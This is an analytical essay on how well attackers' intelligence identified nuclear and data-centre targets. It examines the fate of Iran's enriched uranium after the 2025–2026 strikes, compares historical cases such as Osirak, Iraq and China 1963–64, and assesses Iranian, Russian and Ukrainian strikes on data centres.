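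Accounts differ on how badly the tunnels were damaged. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* calls the complex "heavily damaged". Crellin (2026), in *Much of Iran's near-bomb-grade uranium likely to be in Isfahan*, calls it the only target that apparently escaped bad damage. The first description probably refers to the entrances and the second to the storage area, which is the part that matters for judging whether the uranium survived.

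### The truck with 18 containers

The best public clue to what Iran did with the uranium is a satellite photograph that Airbus took on 9 June 2025, four days before the war. It shows a flatbed truck with 18 blue containers at the south entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. Le Monde reported on the image in March 2026. In an analysis for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), its nuclear editor, François Diaz-Maurin, concluded that Iran "likely" moved highly enriched uranium to Isfahan before the strikes. He calculated that the truck could have carried up to 540 kilograms, "possibly all" of the stock. Some later accounts merged these claims. Fissionstack, for example, wrote that the Bulletin had found that Iran most likely moved the entire stockpile.

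The argument has several steps, which Lebanon24's *صور الأقمار الصناعيّة تفضح إيران... إلى أين نقلت اليورانيوم؟* sets out in the most detail:

1. The truck was delivering. It was about 13 metres long and faced the tunnel, and a loaded truck that was leaving would have had to reverse a long way down a narrow, winding road. A smaller truck with a crane stood behind it.
2. The containers resemble standard packages for radioactive material.
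3. Of the materials that Iran might put in such packages, highly enriched uranium best explains the trouble and the timing.
4. Eighteen such packages could hold up to 534 kilograms of 60 percent uranium, which is more than Iran had.

The first step is strong because anyone can see the evidence for it in the image. The second is reasonable, although a satellite image shows only size, shape and colour. Experts disagree about the third. One told Le Monde that 60 percent uranium was "the best match", according to Iran International's *Iran may have moved enriched uranium before June strikes* (2026). Joseph Rodgers of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in The New York Times' *Where Is Iran’s Highly Enriched Uranium?* that the load might have been other chemicals, from the metal-making process, that Iran wanted to protect.

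The cargo could also have been low-enriched uranium, uranium ore concentrate, medical sources or materials for reinforcing the tunnels. The analysts mostly rejected these explanations because the materials would not need such heavy packages or would not have justified a delivery at that moment. *Satellite Image Shows Mysterious Cargo at Iranian Nuclear Site in 2025* (Balluffier, 2026) also mentions deliberate signalling or deception. The analysts thought deception less likely because the delivery looked hurried, but Iran could also have arranged a decoy in a hurry.

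The fourth step shows only how much the truck could have carried. The same calculation gives a capacity of 1,618 kilograms for 20 percent uranium. Both figures come to about 18 kilograms of uranium-235 per container, so the analysts were apparently using a safety limit on fissile material, which doesn't show how full the containers were.

An estimate from a different starting point gives a wide range. Arab News' *Securing Iran’s enriched uranium by force would be risky and complex* reports that Iran's highly enriched uranium fits in canisters weighing about 50 kilograms each when full, and that estimates of their number run from 26 to about twice that. If 26 canisters held all 440.9 kilograms, each held about 17 kilograms of uranium. If there were 52, each held about 8.5. The truck's load then depends on how many canisters Iran put in each of the 18 containers:

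| Canisters in the whole stock | One canister per container | Two canisters per container |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 305 kg | All 440.9 kg |
| 52 | 153 kg | 305 kg |

In only one of the four combinations was the whole stock on the truck. The image makes it fairly likely that Iran took some highly enriched uranium into the tunnels on 9 June. The evidence that the truck carried the whole stock is that the load would have fitted.

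### The last inspection and Grossi's 200 kilograms

On 9 March 2026 Grossi told reporters in Paris that Isfahan held "a bit more than 200 kg" of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the IAEA last inspected it. That is just under half of the stock. PISM reports that he said "more than half", which would be at least 221 kg. That spring he told the Associated Press that a large percentage of the highly enriched uranium had been at Isfahan when the war broke out. The agency has been vaguer about the rest. Grossi believed that some was at Natanz, with perhaps a smaller amount at Fordow, and that the strikes may have destroyed part of it.

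Some reports say inspectors last saw the material on 10 June 2025, the day after the truck's delivery, while FDD says only that they last saw it a few days before the attack. The delivery and inspection dates are compatible, since Iran could have delivered uranium one day and shown it to inspectors the next. Grossi's remark that IAEA seals should still be on the material in the tunnels suggests that inspectors had handled it.

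But together the dates make it less likely that the truck carried everything. If it had, and inspectors checked the Isfahan tunnels on 10 June, they would have found about 440 kilograms there, and Grossi would have no reason to say 200. The claim could still be true if the inspectors were checking material at another site that day, or if Iran did not show them the new load. Iran could also have moved more uranium between the inspection and the attack, but that would have required another truck. The IAEA could reduce this uncertainty by publishing what its inspectors verified, where and on which day.

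FDD reports that inspectors verified at least 408 kilograms in the tunnels a few days before the attack, which seems to support the larger claim. But the IAEA's total for the whole country on 17 May was 408.6 kilograms, so FDD may have mistaken the national total for the amount at Isfahan.

### Whether the uranium has moved since

In July 2025 a senior Israeli official told Reuters that the stockpile "was not removed and has not been moved since". Iran International's *Iran did not remove 60% enriched uranium from struck nuclear sites* (2025) reported this as meaning that Iran had not taken it away before the American strikes. In that case he could be right even if the truck carried uranium to Isfahan on 9 June, because it would have gone from one known site to another, where Israel could still watch it. If he meant that Iran had moved nothing, the photograph probably contradicts him. He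 was anonymous and gave no evidence, and Israel had a reason to say that its attack had not scattered the uranium.

France's foreign intelligence chief, Nicolas Lerner, was more careful that week. He said the strikes had destroyed a small part of the stock and that Iran still held the rest. France had indications of where it was but could not be certain until the IAEA resumed its work.

Trucks had also appeared at Fordow, where satellites photographed 16 on the access road on 19 June. Most had moved about a kilometre away by the next day. fissionstack at first took the convoys as a sign that Iran was moving uranium to an unknown location. Albright and Jeffrey Lewis of Arms Control Wonk thought the trucks in the images were there to seal the tunnels. As with the tankers in Iraq in 2002, analysts could see the vehicles but had to guess their purpose.

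The case that the uranium stayed at Isfahan rests on the tunnels being blocked. A 50-kilogram canister would fit in a car, which could easily come and go between two satellite passes, but clearing a blocked tunnel takes heavy machines and many days, so satellites are more likely to catch it. Iran International reported that on 9 July 2025 all three entrances were blocked and nobody was digging. The IAEA reported that in early February 2026 there were vehicles near the entrances, which Iran seemed to have filled completely with soil. Grossi said in March that neither the agency nor anyone else watching had seen signs of a transfer, and called it a "widespread assumption" that the material was still there.

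The Times of Israel's *Iran may still have access to enriched uranium*, citing the New York Times, reports that US intelligence saw a "very narrow access point" through which Iran could reach the uranium. A narrow opening would be enough for small canisters of uranium.

American officials also gave different impressions within two weeks. On 8 March 2026 Bloomberg reported growing concern that Iran had moved the stockpile, according to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, March 2026* (2026). On 19 March Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that the agencies had "high confidence" that they knew where it was. The agencies may have learned something in between. But her statement covered only the location, which, even if correct, doesn't establish how much uranium is there or what condition it is in.

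### How the strikes ended continuity of knowledge

Iran had restricted IAEA monitoring since 2021, and the agency had already lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. Inspectors kept up their record of the enriched uranium until the war, though fissionstack dates the whole loss of continuity to 2021.

Inspectors lost access to the sites when the bombing started, and the IAEA later withdrew them from Iran for their safety. A new Iranian law then barred cooperation with the agency, and the last team left in early July. In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, but the agreement collapsed that autumn.

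If inspectors returned, they would have to find, identify and weigh the material again. If they recovered 90 percent of the 440.9 kilograms, the missing 44 kilograms would still be enough for a bomb by the IAEA's standard. Iran could say, truthfully or falsely, that the bombs had destroyed it. Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air, so a burst canister would leave its uranium spread through the rubble, where nobody could weigh it accurately. Even the modest destruction that Lerner described could therefore hide a diversion.

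The strikes led to the loss of inspections, although governments argue about who is to blame. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iranian state media, quotes Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, as arguing that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that nothing technical stops inspectors from going back, and that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. Both sides are partly right, because the attack interrupted the inspections and Iran then chose to keep the inspectors out for well over a year. An attacker should have expected that choice, since Iraq kept inspectors away from Osirak for months after a much smaller Iranian raid in 1980.

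Lyman said in Axios' *What to know about Iran's uranium stockpiles* that the strikes "could have actually increased the security threat" compared with full IAEA access. But Iran had been adding to its stockpile while under inspection. Between 17 May and 13 June 2025, its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent grew by about 32 kilograms, roughly three quarters of the amount needed for a bomb. At that rate, Iran would have added another 600 kilograms or so by November 2026, enough for about 15 more weapons. Inspectors would have measured the increase, but they had no power to stop the enrichment.

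The strikes very probably ended that growth. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in February 2026 that Iran was not enriching, and Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies said in Scientific American's *U.S.’s and Israel’s war with Iran leaves uranium stockpiles uncertain* that Iran could not quickly acquire nuclear weapons. The stock has therefore probably stopped growing, but the attackers know much less about it than they did before. Whether this left them better off depends on what would have happened otherwise. A negotiated limit could have stopped the growth and kept the inspectors, if Iran had agreed to one. The stock that matters most for a first bomb also existed before the attack and, like the French fuel at Osirak, seems largely to have survived it.

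### The plant that inspectors never saw

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the war began. More than a year later it knew almost nothing about the plant. "They don't know anything", a diplomat told Infobae. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material, though diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnel complex.

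The plant could be an empty hall, a hall with pipes and power but no centrifuges, or a working facility, and the length of the setback depends heavily on which it is. If it was empty, the Pentagon's estimate of one to two years may be about right, or even too short. If Iran had installed a few hundred IR-6 centrifuges and they survived, it could have both the uranium and the machines to enrich it inside the same mountain. A group of 175 centrifuges would need about three weeks for each bomb, as calculated above.

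Iran's declaration makes the first two possibilities more likely, since a state already enriching in secret would have had little reason to invite inspectors in. But it didn't give an attacker much reassurance, because the agency had lost count of Iran's centrifuges in 2021, so nobody could work out how many Iran had beyond those at Natanz and Fordow.

This failure differed from the one in Iraq in 1991, when planners did not know what Tarmiya was for. In Iran, planners could have learned from a declaration that the plant was for enrichment, but the strikes began a day before inspectors were due to visit it. The planners had reasons not to wait, including surprise, and Iran might have delayed the visit. Still, waiting one more day might have filled a large gap in the target list by showing where the plant was and whether it was running.

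### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran's retaliation included attacks on data centers. Washington gave Iran's nuclear program as a main reason for the war, eight months after Trump had said the program was obliterated.

The administration's descriptions of the threat were hard to reconcile. Before the attack the president's envoy, Steve Witkoff, said Iran was "a week away" from "industrial grade bomb making material", while Rubio said it was not enriching at all. If Witkoff meant enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, Iran would have needed something like 550 working IR-6 centrifuges to produce it in a week. Rubio's statement implies that none were running. Witkoff's claim could therefore be true only if Iran had a hidden plant or centrifuges it could start at once,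 and he pointed to no evidence of either. Miles Pomper, a colleague of Stewart's, described the threat more usefully by distinguishing the material, which Iran had, from the capability to use it, which the strikes had damaged.

Reports also disagree about how hard the new war hit the nuclear sites. Infobae writes that attackers struck the same facilities again. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* reports no major strikes on them since 2025. The disagreement seems to be about scale. On 2 March Grossi had no indication that any nuclear installation had been hit, and a day later the agency confirmed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz. By the end of the month PISM had counted two strikes on Natanz and no further damage to Fordow or Isfahan. Attackers also struck Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz, in 2026.

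Bombing could do little more against uranium in deep tunnels, so officials discussed sending soldiers to retrieve it. PISM thought this would require complete intelligence on the canisters, control of the air, nuclear experts, heavy equipment and at least a battalion for protection. Rofer considered the closest precedent to be Project Sapphire, in which the United States removed about 600 kilograms of enriched uranium from Kazakhstan in the 1990s. That took a month, even with the Kazakh government's full help.

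If soldiers seized only the uranium at Isfahan, Iran could keep the rest, which PISM estimated would be enough for three or four weapons. The operation would also require an accurate count of the uranium beforehand, which nobody had.

The fighting wound down in April without an agreement. By June Iran had made the uranium harder to reach. *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) relays a CNN report that Iran was collapsing tunnels and laying mines at the access points. American intelligence sources thought that Iran might later use this to claim that it could not reach the material either. The mines and collapsed tunnels are further evidence that something valuable is inside, because Iran would be unlikely to mine the way to an empty tunnel unless it was bluffing. Inspectors would need a long and dangerous excavation to check.

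### The November report and the reward

On 13 November 2026 the IAEA circulated its latest quarterly report. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the agency could not verify the location or state of the 440.9 kilograms, nor of another 8,599.6 kilograms of uranium at lower enrichment. Grossi wrote that he could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful use, which reflects missing evidence and is not a finding of diversion. The agency also could not say how many centrifuges Iran had or whether it had stopped enriching. Its inspectors had made only two visits in the previous three months, both to the nuclear power station at Bushehr.

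The US State Department was offering up to $20 million and possible relocation for information about Iran's nuclear work. The reward might well reach someone who knows where the canisters are, since moving and guarding them takes many people. It will also attract people who know nothing but want the money or relocation, and the Curveball case showed how long a fabricator can be believed when nobody can check his story on the ground. Before June 2025, an inspector could have checked such a story by going to the site and counting the canisters.

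Iran called the offer "appalling" and said that it could turn IAEA inspectors into American spies. Grossi answered with a letter promising efforts to protect confidential information. Iran's complaint is self-serving, but inspectors do need the host state to believe that their notes won't be used to choose targets. Both attacks did follow soon after IAEA findings, as Iran points out, but the United States and Israel had prepared their campaigns long before, so the findings can at most have provided a justification.

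The IAEA's board, which had reported Iran's non-compliance to the UN Security Council in September, met the following week and changed nothing. According to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, the four Western governments demanded access without delay in November, while Iran, Russia and China first wanted an end to the attacks and credible guarantees against new ones. Iranian officials then hardened their terms. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial hostile to Iran, quotes them. It reports that Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said on 21 November that giving up the enriched uranium was a "red line", and that days later Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said the IAEA could not demand inspections until it condemned the attacks.

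Late in November the Institute for Science and International Security drew attention to a new underground site at Behjatabad, midway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. The Times of Israel's *US think tank says Iran rapidly building underground facility* (2026) reports that work began in December 2025, that a second tunnel appeared in June 2026 and that Iran has started building an outer security barrier. The institute found the speed of construction unusual. Iran has many such hardened sites, and the new one could be for missiles. The institute said the site's function was unclear and it could not rule out a nuclear purpose.

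## How far these cases support general rules

Analysts can see the tunnels at Behjatabad but cannot tell what they are for, and attackers have been in similar positions before. The table scores each attacker's beliefs before the strike (or, in 2003, the invasion) on the six questions a decision-maker has to ask. "Uncertain" means the attacker left the question open or later evidence hasn't settled it. "Not asked" means the public record shows no serious attempt to answer it.

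| Case | Does a program exist? | What is the building? | What is it for? | How much time is left? | What other sites exist? | What would survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Uncertain | Right | Uncertain | Uncertain | Right | Uncertain |
| Iraq, 1991 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Uncertain | Wrong | Wrong |
| Sudan, 1998 | Uncertain | Wrong | Uncertain | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
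| Iraq, 2002–03 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Not asked |
| Syria, 2007 | Uncertain | Right | Right | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Iran, 2025 | Uncertain | Right | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Some of these marks reduce a mixed record to one word. In 1991 planners identified Tuwaitha correctly but misread both of Iraq's large enrichment plants, which mattered more. In 2002 analysts identified the ammunition depots correctly but were wrong that the trucks outside were moving chemical weapons. Israel gets a "right" for other sites in 1981 because, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Iraq had one main chokepoint. Another reader could fairly change several marks. As they stand, only 7 of the 36 answers were right, and 4 of those identified a building.

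No estimate of the time left was rated "right", partly because a strike destroys the evidence. After Israel bombed Osirak, nobody could find out when the reactor would have produced enough plutonium for a bomb. The 2002 estimate is the only one that later evidence clearly refuted, and investigators could search for that evidence because troops had occupied Iraq.

### Buildings, purposes and materials

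The table is weaker evidence than it seems for the common claim that intelligence is better at finding large fixed buildings than at judging their purpose, listing all of them or tracking material that can move. Most of the correct identifications were easy because the owners had not hidden the buildings. Analysts took about six years to identify Al-Kibar, which Syria had disguised, and did not recognise the enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat until after the 1991 Gulf War.

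In all three places, though, agencies had the building on file or in a photograph before they understood what it did. This supports the narrower claim that agencies can often locate a large building but may need years, an inspector or a source inside to learn its purpose.

The claim about movable material has the most consistent support. In all four cases of strikes on nuclear sites, at least some of the nuclear material survived. The bombs did not reach that material, though inspectors had usually counted it beforehand.

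Even this rule has an exception. During the Second World War, the Allies repeatedly attacked a plant in German-occupied Norway that made heavy water, which Germany's reactor design needed. In 1944 Germany tried to ship the heavy water out by ferry, which exposed it to saboteurs who knew which boat was carrying it. They sank the ferry in a lake, as Fuhrmann recounts.

### What six cases can show

Even if these six cases were independent and drawn at random, they would be too few to estimate reliably how often intelligence succeeds. Attackers identified the building correctly in four of the six, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 22 to 96 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). The four strikes that left nuclear material behind are also weaker evidence than they look, because even if each strike had only a 50 percent chance of leaving material behind, all four would do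 so one time in 16.

The cases aren't independent either. Three of them concern Iraq, and earlier cases shaped later ones. Iraq dispersed its program after the 1981 raid, which helped it deceive planners in 1991. Analysts remembered that deception, which made them too ready to believe in 2002 that Iraq had hidden weapons. American agencies also supplied many of the judgments in five of the six cases, so a habit of theirs could appear in all five and look like a general rule.

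The cases are much better evidence of how intelligence mistakes happen than of how often they happen. Tarmiya alone proves that analysts can have a plant on file without knowing its function. But even dozens of similar cases would not show how common this mistake is unless someone had also counted the plants whose function analysts identified correctly.

### Larger samples

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied a larger set of cases, covering the instances from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Their statistical tests found that a state was more likely to do so when it had a history of violent conflict with the target, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two states had divergent foreign policy interests. Fear of retaliation or of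 international condemnation did not appear to hold states back.

Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same main result. On the model's scale, the estimated effect of violent conflict is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so the 95 percent range runs from about 0.9 to 4.8. Past conflict therefore very probably matters, but the size of its effect is unclear. The rerun also didn't test whether the result would hold under different modelling choices.

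The finding on retaliation and condemnation is hard to reconcile with what individual governments did. Fuhrmann himself reports that India did not bomb Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant partly because it feared condemnation, and that the United States did not attack Chinese and North Korean sites partly because of the military consequences. One possible explanation is that the dataset combines attacks with plans. A government may plan an attack despite the likely consequences but then decide against carrying it out because of them, and a model that counts plans and attacks as the same outcome would not detect that difference.

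In 2011 the same two researchers studied 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007 to see whether attacks delay proliferation. They found some evidence that peacetime attacks had modestly delayed the target's program. Wartime attacks did worse, often because the operation failed or the attacker didn't know where the critical sites were. They also noted that the attacks that worked came well before a bomb was imminent, when an attacker has the weakest case under international law. Evidence of what a building is for is often weakest at that stage too.

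These results deserve some caution. The attacks Fuhrmann lists on states without nuclear weapons targeted the programs of only four countries: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Several hit the same plant, so the 16 attacks provide far fewer than 16 independent tests. The argument that peacetime attacks delay programs also relies heavily on Osirak, where it is still disputed how long the delay was and whether there was one at all. The researchers also studied why states attack and whether attacks work, not how often the intelligence was right.

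### Missing strikes, secret successes and public failures

A government can't bomb a building it hasn't found, so any collection of strikes consists mostly of cases in which the attacker had found a building or thought it had. It leaves out cases in which intelligence agencies found nothing, as Israel's did in Libya. The table therefore probably makes agencies look better at finding buildings than they are.

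It also leaves out strikes that governments planned and abandoned. Fuhrmann lists many. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack South Africa's Y Plant, and Washington did not respond positively. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Kahuta in the 1980s, and India called it off at the last minute.

Where Fuhrmann explains why a government held back from a strike, the reason is usually the expected consequences or the lack of a partner. He quotes President George W. Bush, who turned down an Israeli request to bomb al-Kibar. Bush wrote that the Air Force could have destroyed the reactor, "no sweat", but that bombing it without warning or announced justification would have caused "severe blowback". Doubts about the target may have mattered more than these accounts suggest, since leaders don't record every reason.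 If doubts about intelligence often stopped strikes, the strikes governments carried out would be the ones with the best intelligence.

Secrecy hides some intelligence successes. An agency that learns a building's purpose from a spy has good reason not to announce it, and if sabotage or diplomacy then stops the project, the public may never hear of it. The intelligence success at al-Kibar might have stayed hidden if the United States had not published the photographs.

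Governments often hold inquiries into intelligence failures, but rarely into successes. Much of what outsiders know about the aluminum tubes and Curveball comes from official investigations of the Iraq estimate.

If intelligence errors become public more often than correct assessments, the public record can greatly overstate how often agencies are wrong. In an invented example, agencies make 100 assessments and get 20 wrong. Inquiries expose 15 of the errors, but only 10 of the 80 correct assessments become public. Outsiders see 25 assessments, 15 of them wrong, and conclude that the agencies fail 60 percent of the time, when the actual rate is 20 percent.

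Intelligence looks worse than it is when successes stay secret and failures become public, and better than it is when the known cases leave out targets that nobody found. Nobody has measured either effect, so there is no reason to assume that they cancel out.

### China, 1963–64

China's nuclear program is a check from outside the sample, because the United States considered striking it but didn't. Burr and Richelson reconstruct the planning from declassified files in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy's officials studied air attacks and sabotage by teams from Taiwan, and sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action. In December 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff completed a plan for a conventional air attack on China's nuclear facilities.

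Washington had misjudged which plant would supply China's first bomb. Analysts expected China to use plutonium, as earlier nuclear powers had in their first bombs. In March 1963 a U-2 spy plane photographed a heavily guarded complex at Baotou that resembled a French plutonium reactor. *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), a national intelligence estimate since published by the State Department, identified it as a small reactor able to make enough plutonium for one or two crude weapons a year. Baotou was actually a fuel plant that made uranium tetrafluoride, a compound used in producing enriched uranium.

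Analysts had correctly identified the other important plant, at Lanzhou, as a gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium, but they thought making weapons-grade uranium would take at least twice the floor area of the plant's main building. They therefore estimated that such production would begin no earlier than 1966, and more likely in 1968 or 1969. Lanzhou produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium in January 1964. Taiwan's intelligence service had believed in 1963 that the plant was already active, but apparently nobody in Washington took the report seriously.

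The 1963 estimate nevertheless came close on the date of China's first test. It gave early 1964 as the earliest possibility and late 1964 or 1965 if China ran into normal difficulties. China tested on 16 October 1964. Judged by the date alone, the estimate looks right, but analysts had calculated that date from a reactor that did not exist.

A year later, CIA analysts had better evidence but made a worse forecast. *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), dated 26 August, correctly identified a test site at Lop Nur and judged that it could be ready in about two months. But the analysts thought the supposed reactor at Baotou could not supply a bomb before mid-1965, so they expected the test after the end of 1964. They admitted that it was "incongruous" to prepare a test site without a device nearly ready, and attributed this to uneven progress. Two prominent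 nuclear advisers then told the CIA that it was wrong to assume the bomb would use plutonium. China tested a bomb seven weeks after the estimate.

The analysts had also considered that they might have missed a second reactor, and noted that they had photographed only about half of the suitable locations. But the plant that supplied the bomb was already on their list, as Tarmiya was in the Iraqi case.

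In September 1963 Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men to distant sites such as Baotou. A successful raid on Baotou alone would have damaged China's uranium supply but left the enrichment plant at Lanzhou intact. A wider air attack might have hit Lanzhou too, even though analysts thought the plant was years from contributing to a weapon. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner who studied the options in 1964, warned that the United States might not have identified every target, and thought an attack would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years.

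These intelligence gaps counted against a strike, but they don't seem to have been decisive. According to Burr and Richelson, President Lyndon Johnson wanted above all to avoid a war with China and faced an election in November, and the Soviet Union would not cooperate. Robert Johnson had also argued that a nuclear-armed China would remain cautious.

American scientists discovered the mistake when they found uranium-235 in the debris from the test. Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the cabinet that this was a surprise, according to diary entries in Burr and Richelson (2001), *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*. If the United States had bombed Baotou and delayed the test, officials might have credited the delay to the destruction of a plutonium reactor, and they might never have learned from the ruins that they were wrong.

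### Yongbyon, 1994

Intelligence affected the timing of the North Korean crisis more than its outcome. American officials learned that North Korea was about to remove fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon and extract the plutonium. Ashton Carter, then an assistant secretary of defense, told PBS that the rods held enough plutonium for five or six bombs. The Pentagon planned a strike with cruise missiles and stealth aircraft, and Carter said the Pentagon was "very confident" the strike would destroy the reactor and entomb the plutonium.

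Defense Secretary William Perry decided against the strike because he expected North Korea to retaliate against South Korea, as he explains in the Los Angeles Times' *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn’t go to war* (2017). He had little doubt that the Pentagon could destroy the target. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, said in the Washington Examiner's *History lesson* that nobody thought a strike would stop the weapons program.

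The uncertainty was again about material that could be moved. Harvard Magazine's *The Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003) reports that North Korea had extracted some plutonium in 1989, possibly enough for one or two bombs, and that nobody outside the country knew where it was. The planned strike could have buried the rods at Yongbyon, but it could not have targeted that plutonium.

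## What attackers knew about the data centers struck in 2026

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*, an article by a Georgia Tech doctoral researcher, describes this as the first time a country deliberately attacked commercial data centers in wartime. By late October US and Israeli forces had hit data centers in Tehran, Russia had hit them in Kyiv, and Ukraine had hit five in Russia.

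Most of the data centers struck in 2026 belonged to cloud providers, companies that rent computing to many customers at once. A cloud data center is usually easy to find because it is huge, stands above ground and belongs to a company that wants customers. Its purpose depends on who is renting the computers inside, which outsiders cannot see and which can change within hours.

Attackers also have a legal reason to allege military use. Flora's *Data center, non solo energia e acqua* explains that, under the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian building becomes a lawful target only if it makes a real contribution to military operations and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. A government that has bombed a data center therefore has good reason to say that the building served the enemy's forces, whether or not it knew this beforehand, so the claim alone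 is weak evidence.

| Target and attacker | How well known was the site? | Attacker's stated reason | Other evidence of its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, UAE and Bahrain (Iran) | Commercial sites of a famous company | Support for US military and intelligence work | Commercial cloud; no public proof of US military data |
| Two sites in Tehran (US and Israel) | Unclear | Unclear | A monitoring group linked one to the Revolutionary Guards |
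| Data centers in Kyiv (Russia) | Named commercial sites | Service to Ukraine's armed forces | Homes, banks and broadcasters used them; military use unproven |
| Yandex, three sites (Ukraine) | Known commercial sites | Retaliation; disrupting military services | Commercial cloud; two reportedly held AI supercomputers |
| Sberbank, Balakovo (Ukraine) | Known project | Part of the same campaign | AI center still under construction |
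| VKontakte, St. Petersburg (Ukraine) | Known company | Part of the same campaign | Served a social network |

### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

A drone also exploded near an Amazon building in Bahrain in early March, but Iran probably wasn't aiming at it, according to the Georgia Tech article. Later attacks in Bahrain were more clearly deliberate. The Financial Times reported another drone strike on an Amazon site there on 1 April, and on 21 July the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, claimed to have destroyed Amazon's data center. Amazon never confirmed this. Satellite images did show extensive damage, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report reprinted by Egypt Independent.

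Sources differ on how the Guards explained the March strikes. Cobb County Courier's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, a reprint of the Georgia Tech article, reports that they claimed to have hit data centers supporting "the enemy's" military and intelligence activities. ČT24's *Datacentra poprvé čelí fyzickým útokům. Nemají ochranu, Írán vyvíjí tlak, říká expert* cites Iranian state television as saying that the Guards attacked to uncover the centers' role in such activities. If that translation is accurate, the Guards were saying that they had not yet established the military use.

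Their July statement was more specific, justifying the strike on the ground that Amazon provides cloud services for US military intelligence. Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but the contract does not show which buildings are used for the work. The Courier quotes researchers at Just Security, an online forum on national security law, who noted that the United States requires cloud companies to keep government and military data inside the country or on its military bases. Moving such data to Amazon's Gulf sites would have needed special authorization, and the researchers knew of none. The Intercept (2026) reports that Microsoft has its Pentagon-only cloud regions in Iowa and Virginia, and that Amazon offers similar regions but keeps their locations secret.

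A government might not announce such an authorization, so the lack of a known one proves little. Armed forces also use ordinary commercial data centers abroad. Just Security notes that an Israeli military intelligence unit reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands. Iran's suspicion was therefore reasonable, but Iran needed evidence about these particular buildings.

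A military's contract with a cloud company is weak evidence that the military uses any particular data center. Suppose the company runs 100 data centers and the military uses five. An attacker who knows only that the contract exists and picks a building at random has a 5 percent chance of hitting one that the military uses. The chance is lower if the building is in a country where the military's own rules normally prevent it from keeping data. American officials made a similar leap in 1998, when they inferred from bin Laden's payments to a Sudanese state body that he was involved in one factory.

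Iranian commentary has also failed to establish what the data centers did for the military. Young Journalists Club, an Iranian news agency, accepts that an attacker must examine a data center's actual role in military operations, but it calls Iran's strikes legitimate because the targets supported American operations, which is the point in dispute.

Iran may have needed to know only which company owned a data center, not who was using it. The Georgia Tech researcher wrote in Asia Times (2026) that it was unclear whether the US military used these data centers, and that Iran may have wanted to punish the Emirates for their ties with Washington. The Guards' published list of 29 technology targets in the region fits that explanation fairly well. It included sites belonging to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, and their obvious common feature was American ownership.

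### Tehran

Less is publicly known about the American and Israeli strikes. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026) relays a report that the two countries hit at least two data centers in Tehran in the first days of the war. Holistic Resilience, a nonprofit that tracks air strikes, linked one of the centers to the Revolutionary Guards.

That link is better evidence of military use than Amazon's contract is, because the Guards are a military force. But they also have large civilian businesses, so a data center connected to them could be handling missile data or a construction company's payroll. The group's finding doesn't show which, or what the other data center was for.

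### Russia's strikes in Kyiv

A Russian missile destroyed a backup government data center in Kyiv in February 2022. In September 2026, Russia began striking commercial ones. *«Скорбная Data»*, from the Russian outlet RTVI, lists the targets by company and date. They included BeMobile's data center on Kurenivska Street, with room for up to 400 server cabinets, and Parkovy, reputedly Ukraine's largest, in a congress and exhibition center. The operators sold their services to the public, so Russia hardly needed spies to find the buildings.

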